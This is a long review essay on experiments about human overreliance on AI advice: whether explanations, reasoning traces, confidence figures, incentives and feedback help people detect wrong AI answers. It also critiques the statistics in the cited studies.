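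Participants rated the forcing designs slightly worse than the simple ones, but the differences were fairly small. On a five-point scale, they scored the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity and the simple ones 2.64. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly so, and found them no more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between performance and acceptability, based largely on the finding that participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation may reflect how trusting the participants were as much as the effects of the designs.

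The benefit also varied between participants. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% on questions where the AI's advice was wrong. Among other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient to remove.

### When checking is worth the effort

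Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits of doing so, though not necessarily consciously. If people instead accepted wrong advice out of mental habit, the natural remedy would be to interrupt them. The paper describes this weighing of effort and benefits in words, but it can be written as a simple inequality.

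Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, as the person sees it, and let *V* be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked earns (1 − *q*)*V* on average. If checking costs *c* and always leads to the right answer, it earns *V* − *c*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*c* < *qV*.

A person can check by solving the problem alone, at cost *c*(alone), or by following the explanation, at cost *c*(explanation). An explanation will change someone's behaviour only if

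*c*(explanation) < *qV* ≤ *c*(alone).

People can check a prediction without help if the task is easy, and they won't use an explanation that is laborious to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments fell into these two categories, since the reviews were easy to judge unaided and the LSAT rationales took work to follow.

The account was tested on 731 people using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, and when its answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

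| What varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| A highlighted route or no explanation, in small, medium and large mazes | Highlights reduced it in large mazes, with no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| A highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Lower with highlights in medium and large mazes |
| A route that turned blue after crossing a wall | None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer |
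| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct large maze | Lower with 50 cents |

Written directions worked no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlights. In another study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get help, and they gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions.

The bonus illustrates the inequality. If a participant expects the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, checking is worth up to 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Raising the bonus fiftyfold still had less effect than adding highlights, with estimated differences of 0.93 and 2.47 respectively on the scale of the statistical models. Money also cannot be the only benefit of checking, because many participants in the studies without a bonus checked even though they earned the same $4 however they answered.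 Some said they enjoyed the mazes.

The results for the medium mazes fit less well. People overrelied on the AI more in these mazes than in small ones, which suggests that checking had become too much trouble, but highlights did not produce the predicted improvement. The same reasoning also implies that explanations must be easier to follow when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were wrong on only one maze in fifty, checking at the higher bonus would be worth 1 cent, and an explanation would have to take a tenth as much effort to follow to have the same effect.

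These experiments also tested explanations under conditions that favored them. A wrong answer always came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas real explanations can look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

### Whether an explanation lets people verify the answer

For many tasks, no explanation can make an AI's answer easy to check. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the opening lines, which praise the special effects. Those may be exactly the words that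 determined the label, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, the person has to read the whole review, as they would have done without the AI.

An explanation can verify one claim and not another. A highlighted route through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but to verify that it is the nearest exit, a person would need to see the shortest route to every exit. If the highlighted route goes through a wall, that doesn't prove that no legal route exists. When a classifier predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, nothing in the file can verify the prediction, because the answer depends partly on events that haven't happened.

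Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's prediction. People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five cases where the explanations allowed this, but in only three of the other 24. Those three include both types of task that Bansal and colleagues tested, where people did just as well with a confidence figure and no explanation.

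This split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of their five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies where the AI alone did better. They also noted that nobody had reported the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used.

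The argument accounts well for the results with beer reviews, LSAT questions and highlighted mazes. It needs the cost-benefit account to explain why written directions failed, since people with enough patience could have used them to verify the answer. The meal experiment is harder to explain, because being able to check the AI was evidently not enough to make people do it. Participants could have compared its ingredient list with the photograph, yet only 8% recovered from its errors when the explanation appeared at once.

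People who can spot every AI error must still find the right answer themselves when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with the AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%.

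Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the encyclopedia confirms that Einstein was born in Ulm, it doesn't matter whether the AI used the encyclopedia to produce its answer. This reasoning works for questions with a checkable answer, but it would not help Kenji, the job applicant in the earlier example, because his objection depends on whether the employer's model used his race.

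### What the pooled results add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

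The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, and when people did, the combination beat them by 0.46. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In judging fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

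Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways.

One such difference may be whether participants learned the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 results.

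No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else could be the cause. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence figure. Feedback is also scarce in many real decisions. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.35, much as in the earlier analysis. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

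This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons. The gains also may not reflect better judgment, because people can score higher just by agreeing more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. A comparison with the AI alone would be more informative, but only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed one.

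## Experiments in which people check a language model's reasoning

A language model can write out a chain of claims, and the reader can object to any one of them. This seems a better basis for catching errors than a classifier's explanation that highlights a few words, but the chain takes longer to read, and fluent writing can make a wrong one convincing. Researchers have recently tested how people handle such text on exam problems, short word problems, moral judgments and logic questions.

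### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted readers who could follow a solution but could not have produced it. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace anyone can read, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were correct. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

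One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of about the same size each saw the answers along with either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation arguing for the answer, or a two-sided explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation from the problem and the answer alone, so neither described how R1 had reached the answer.

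| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates is a simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Half the answers were right, so a text that persuaded people equally well whether the answer was right or wrong could not have raised the share of correct judgments.

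In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures for traces don't support this.

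Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and was 41.9% with traces. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group did. People who saw the summary also did both, but by smaller margins.

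The significance tests in the appendix all compare the two-sided explanation with another display, so the paper never tests whether a trace is better than only the answer. People shown the two-sided explanation made more correct judgments than people shown only the answer (p = .032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Their judgments did not differ significantly from those of people shown the trace. They also accepted fewer wrong answers than people shown the one-sided explanation (p = .017), but not significantly fewer than people shown only the answer (p = .156).

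Even the two significant results are uncertain. In the same appendix's comparison of raw proportions, the interval for the two-sided explanation's advantage over the bare answer runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points of accuracy, and the interval for its advantage over the one-sided explanation also includes zero. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each acceptance rate is uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction. The data suggest that some text is better than none for people who can't solve the problem, but there are too few data to rank the kinds of text.

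### What readers did with traces and counterarguments

The paper's sample problem is a definite integral that R1 solved correctly. The two-sided explanation gives the solution and then lists ways the answer might be wrong. For example, someone who calculated an inner integral as −1 instead of 1 would get option B. The list shows where mistakes are possible but gives no evidence that R1 made one. This is useful to readers who can redo the integral, but others can only judge how worrying the list sounds.

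That could still help if DeepSeek V3 raised more specific or more serious objections when the answer was wrong, but Palod and colleagues did not examine the content of the objections. The group given two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the group given no explanation, but was better at choosing which to accept. This rules out the explanation that hearing both sides simply made people more suspicious.

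The trace for the same problem runs to several hundred words. It derives the key symmetry property twice, with a passage questioning it in between, and ends with how to format the answer for a computer program. The researchers expected the whole study to take about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem. Participants also had little financial reason to read closely, since guessing earned 12.5 cents per problem on average and a perfect check added only another 12.5 cents. Under the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes, few people would work through a page of calculus for that amount.

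So if traces did help, it was probably not because people checked them step by step. After each problem, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called 83% of one-sided explanations helpful, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces, although the trace was the only text that R1 had produced while working out its answer.

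Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they called the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful. The published rates imply that they rejected only about 16% of the wrong answers in the first case and about 78% in the second. They may have treated a trace they could follow as a sign that the answer was right. The rates also imply that this sign was weak, since about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer.

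Participants' prior knowledge also seems to have mattered. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged correctly 47% of the time with only the answer, 57% with the summary or the two-sided explanation, and 59% with the trace. On problems where they said they knew the answer, the order was nearly reversed. They judged correctly 80% of the time with only R1's answer, 64% with the trace, and 62% with the two-sided explanation. Perhaps the extra text led some people to abandon a sound judgment. These subgroups are probably small, though, since the researchers deliberately recruited people who lacked the expertise to solve the problems.

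### Finding an error in a few short steps

Participants in that experiment could only accept or reject a final answer, but Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked people to say where the reasoning went wrong. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems, questions that combine facts from several passages, and logic puzzles, each in six formats. They then planted one error at a known step in some of the solutions. The 50 participants were students in courses that the study's lead investigator taught.

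GPT-5 wrote these texts in response to prompts such as "Let's think step by step". They average about four steps and read like worked solutions in a textbook, so they are very different from R1's traces.

| Format | Flagged a sound solution | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | Votes for "most helpful overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
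| Plain step by step | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Reusable template, then solve | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

The results show how well people managed three of the steps in a successful objection: noticing an error, locating it and stating what is wrong. People were almost perfect at noticing errors in every format. Their success at locating them depended heavily on the format and was highest with the plain step-by-step solution. Stating the objection was difficult in every format. When people who had picked the right step chose a description of the error from a short list, they were correct in only 43 of 109 cases. The list may have caused some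 of those mistakes, because a wrong number can look like either a bad calculation or a bad premise.

Participants probably noticed nearly all the errors in large part because of the experiment's design. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. Anyone who had just read a correct solution to the problem could spot a number that had changed. A person using a chatbot normally has only one solution, so they can't make that comparison.

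Lim and colleagues report no significance tests between formats, and the groups are small. The difference in false alarms between the plain format and plan-then-solve is only three judgments. The evidence for a difference in locating errors is stronger, since a standard exact test on those counts gives p ≈ .004. But six formats make 15 possible pairs, and this pair stands out because its difference is large, so the result needs to be replicated.

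The researchers also planted errors unevenly across formats. In the arithmetic problems and logic puzzles, they put errors into all six formats. In the questions about facts, they used only the subproblem and template formats, because there they could change one fact without altering the source passages. This doesn't bias the comparison between the plain and plan-then-solve formats, since neither contained these factual errors. But comparing either of them with the subproblem or template format mixes the effects of layout and type of error. The template format may have looked bad for locating mistakes partly because some of its mistakes were harder to find.

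The problems were also easy for GPT-5, because the researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidates that it solved correctly in every format. They then planted errors in nine of those. A planted error can stand out because the text around it is correct. But when a model misunderstands a problem, its later steps may all be consistent with the misunderstanding, leaving no odd step for the reader to notice.

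### Preference and performance

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that served them worse. The overall vote is weak evidence for this, since plan-then-solve beat the plain format by only 13 votes to 11. Participants' answers to narrower questions were often sensible. They most often named the plain format as easiest for detecting incorrect steps, and subproblems as easiest for seeing where the reasoning went wrong. With subproblems, participants located 19 of 21 errors, the second-best result, but they also raised false alarms at the highest rate.

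The mismatch is clearer for plan-then-solve on its own. More people chose it than any other format for judging whether the reasoning was reliable and for feeling confident about whether to trust it, yet participants located little more than half of the errors in it. This may be because a plan introduces quantities early and uses them later, so a reader who notices something odd has more than one place where the error could be, though the study was not designed to test this.

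The paper also presents the trust ratings as a warning. On a separate problem, participants rated how far they would rely on each solution for a real decision, and the plain format scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5. But all of these solutions were sound, so relying on them was appropriate, and the ratings can't show whether people would have relied as much on a flawed one.

### Missing steps

The errors in GPT-5's solutions were wrong statements that a reader could point to, but reasoning can also fail by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared the two kinds of error in an experiment with 800 online workers. Each worker judged a single item: a photograph, a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images,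 wrote the reasoning.

The researchers left some of the reasoning unchanged and altered the rest. They created omissions by deleting a step that mattered to the verdict and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap, contradictions by rewriting a step to conflict with an earlier one, and inventions by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the photograph nor the description. Half the verdicts matched the moral label in the scenarios' source data set. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

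| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the photograph, but catching an omission requires knowing what the argument needed. Park and colleagues suggest that people may also fill in a missing step themselves because it seems too obvious to mention. This is often reasonable, since people regularly leave out obvious premises and an argument with a true but unstated premise isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the 60% who reported no error may have applied a more sensible standard than the researchers did.

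Omissions are still a problem in reasoning summaries because readers can't tell whether a summary skipped a routine calculation or the step that went wrong. In the exam experiment, the gap between right and wrong answers was 15 points with the summary and 21 points with the full trace. The smaller gap is consistent with the summary leaving out something useful, but with so few judgments, the difference could easily be due to chance.

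Using another model to check the reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. When the researchers asked six models to look for errors in the same material, the models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. In a further test, prompting specifically for missing premises raised the detection of omissions to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the reasoning that had no errors.

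Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common flaw in models' own moral reasoning, occurring in about 56–68% of the chains they profiled. This estimate is doubtful. It comes from an AI judge, GPT-5.2, which in a follow-up with the original prompt found errors of any type in only 23% of the chains it wrote. The larger figure may therefore be a share of the errors found, not of all chains. Park and colleagues also report that the judging prompt wrongly flags about 20% of clean reasoning, a rate close to that 23%.

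### Disagreeing with the verdict

People reported errors much more often when the verdict was wrong by the data set's standard, even in clean reasoning, where the rate rose from 4% to 27%. Park and colleagues take this kind of pattern as a sign that people examine reasoning less when they agree with the outcome.

Results split by whether the verdict matched the label suggest that people were more willing to report an error when the two differed, but hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. People flagged contradictions 51 percentage points more often than clean reasoning when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it didn't. For omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points.

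Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been justified. A chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong moral verdict presumably contains an error, even if it is not one of the three kinds the researchers looked for. The labels are not definitive either, since they record annotators' opinions about situations on which people disagree.

In practice, this pattern would mean that people rarely object to bad reasons for an outcome they find acceptable. A bank customer who gets the loan, for example, is unlikely to ask whether the model misread the file. People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who read reasoning without errors, with averages of 3.12 and 3.23 on the seven-point scale, while those who spotted an error averaged 1.99. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice or miss an error, so more trusting people may have been less likely to notice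 one.

The researchers also varied the wording, replacing neutral phrases with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", or with markers of certainty such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The drop for confident wording was statistically significant, but ratings of trust and agreement barely changed.

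It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at detecting errors. The three rates average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning in the table and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds, so they appear to include clean reasoning. If so, confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct objections. Either way, it reduced the number of objections, and a model can easily sound certain.

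### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The text in these experiments covered different subjects, which may matter as much as how it was written. Cohen and colleagues tested written explanations on visual puzzles, in which the solver infers the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and on LSAT logic questions like those that Bansal and colleagues used.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their own answer after each step. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised image model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence did not change significantly after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

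The explanation also did not help people recover from the AI's errors. In the trials analysed, participants were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation. The sample was small, and, unlike in ordinary use, each block of puzzles ended once a participant had disagreed with the AI four times. The before-and-after comparison is still informative because the same people became surer of their answers after seeing the explanation without getting more of them right.

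In a larger experiment, 100 students worked on ten puzzles each, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Those working alone scored 24.6%, while the four groups with AI support scored 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with a probability for each option. However, the test across the groups fell just short of significance (p = .055), and the samples were small, with only 20 people per group and four wrong AI answers per person.

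Another 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| AI answer and a human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

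Here the model's explanation improved both kinds of judgment. Of the 24-point gain over the answer alone, 16 points came from accepting more of the right answers and 8 from correcting more of the wrong ones. The explanation was also the only form of support that helped people outperform the AI, which would have scored 60% by itself. People still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

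This result is surprising because an explanation of a wrong answer gives people reasons to believe it. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations of LSAT answers made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues reused the human-written explanations from that study, which again did much worse than the model's. Readers rated ChatGPT-5's explanations clearer, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 3.70 for the human-written ones. The weak point in an argument for a wrong answer may be easier to see when the argument is clear, whereas an unclear argument may leave readers with only the conclusion.

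The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal questions because they can lay out the structure of the argument the reader is already examining. With a grid of shapes, the reader has to translate the verbal explanation back into a picture. This is plausible, but the researchers also used different models for the two tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first study, and for some of them the researchers had to give it the number of shapes. Its explanations may have failed because it processed the images poorly.

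The LSAT result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It depends on 20 people per group and on four particular questions that the model got wrong. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the improvement in error recovery is statistically significant.

### Whether ease of checking explains the differences

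Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. If so, people should do better when the text is easier to check. The best evidence comes from the moral scenarios, where only the type of flaw changed and the people, task and writing style stayed the same. Readers did well when they could compare a sentence with another sentence or with the photograph, and badly when they had nothing to compare it with. The pattern is similar across experiments, with people good at finding a wrong step in a four-step solution but poor at rejecting wrong answers to calculus problems. This comparison is looser because the experiments used different measures, models and participants.

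People's sense that they understand an explanation can differ from their ability to check it. Students rated the written explanations of the visual puzzles 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, though the explanations did not improve their accuracy. In the experiment with six formats, people found the subproblem format harder to follow than most of the others, yet they located nearly all the errors in it. Checking seems to depend on whether readers can compare a particular claim with something they already have, such as the question, a source or a sum they can redo.

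The long traces fit this account least well. They were the hardest text to check in any of these experiments, and participants called them the least helpful, but people who read them judged as accurately as those who read arguments for and against. A reader who can't follow the mathematics may still notice repeated expressions of doubt and restarts in the trace. Palod and colleagues did not test whether these accompanied wrong answers. If they do, readers could benefit from a trace without checking its steps, and a summary that left out the false starts would remove evidence that the answer might be wrong.

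The experiments probably overstate how often people would catch errors in ordinary use. All participants knew they were judging an AI's work, and in two of the experiments the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick answer isn't prompted to look for errors.

The participants also had no way to act on the reasoning. Lim and colleagues point out that their participants could not ask follow-up questions or request a different explanation. An interface that let people edit a step and rerun the rest would give them another way to check the reasoning. A reader who suspected that a price in a word problem should be 12 and not 21 could change it and see whether the total changed. The reader would not have to redo the later steps or put the objection into words, which many participants found difficult. The reader would still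 have to find the suspicious step, and the test would mean little if the model's answer did not depend on that step.

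## Experiments on persuasive explanations and wrong advice

Several recent experiments give people an AI that is sometimes or nearly always wrong and don't ask them to look for its errors, which is closer to ordinary use. These experiments show how readily people accept wrong advice that comes with little reasoning, and a few also test whether a fuller or more persuasive explanation changes this.

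### Trick questions and an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven questions that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale.

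Participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. That is a discrimination ratio of 1.16 on Bo and colleagues' measure, not far above the ratio of 1 that would mean they followed right and wrong advice equally often.

The assistant misled people less often than four times in five, because its wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and many would have given it anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, compared with 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all questions, including those where people didn't open the chat. If the assistant had no effect on those questions, it lowered accuracy by about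 27 points where people did open the chat. On that estimate, about a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer they would have reached alone.

People with the assistant were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

Acceptance rates varied between experiments. In a second experiment with 485 people, those without a time limit followed 80% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. Those with 30 seconds per question followed 67% of the right advice and 72% of the wrong advice. The time limit had no statistically significant effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and neither group was good at it.

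A third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The discrimination ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.60, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

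Money and feedback also made people better at answering the questions themselves, which complicates the result. On a single question without the assistant, accuracy was 64% with money and feedback and 42% without. On questions where the assistant was wrong, it was 46% and 31%. The gap between working alone and having a wrong assistant was 19 points with money and feedback and 12 without. People given money and feedback resisted more of the bad advice, but they also had more correct answers that bad advice could change.

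### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People have to doubt an answer before they can object to it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice removes that doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them.

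The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would be wrong, so the experiments can't show how often AI advice misleads people in general. The questions asked about details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. When asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical nature. She drives a Toyota Aygo. Three newer models that the researchers tried also failed the question about Monica's car but often got the other questions right.

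In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Version of the experiment | Incentive | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
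|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once; participants rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of the payment rule with every question; no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Same, but AI advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, the incentive raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in each version. This may be partly because people asked for advice less often. In the version with reminders and optional advice, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. The reminders also made people with AI more willing to decline to answer, though they still declined far less often than people without it. Under the payment rule, the averages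 in that same version imply that someone with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions and someone without it lost 3 cents, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

Following the AI's advice could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were ones the AI would fail. Without AI or an incentive, their average confidence was only 30 out of 100. Someone who is 30% sure of an answer and thinks a chatbot gets such questions right half the time has good reason to take the chatbot's answer.

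More worryingly, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% in the version that measured confidence, so the advice must have misled some people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Average confidence meanwhile rose to 76, and people who are that sure have little reason to check.

Doubt doesn't always lead to a correction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some participants who let more of the errors into their work hesitated over a response, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the error. They could have used a search engine, but the researchers had told them to complete the tasks with the chatbot, which may have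 encouraged them to ask it instead.

### Adding a paragraph of reasons

These experiments tested access to an AI but did not vary the explanation that came with its answers. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a secondary-school student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the others read a paragraph supporting the prediction in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The paragraph appeared word by word to make people less likely to skip it. After each of 20 cases, participants learned the right answer.

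Instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive hardly changed its predictions. The model gave the same prediction under all three instructions in 111 of 116 cases. It was right about 70% of the time in each style, so the strength of its language did not indicate whether a prediction was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44), but reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, did (p = .03). The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but it didn't. In the pairwise tests, only readers of the neutral text followed significantly more predictions than people who saw the prediction alone (p = .03). The evidence that the persuasive text increased reliance was weaker (p just under .09), and the extremely persuasive text made no significant difference. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

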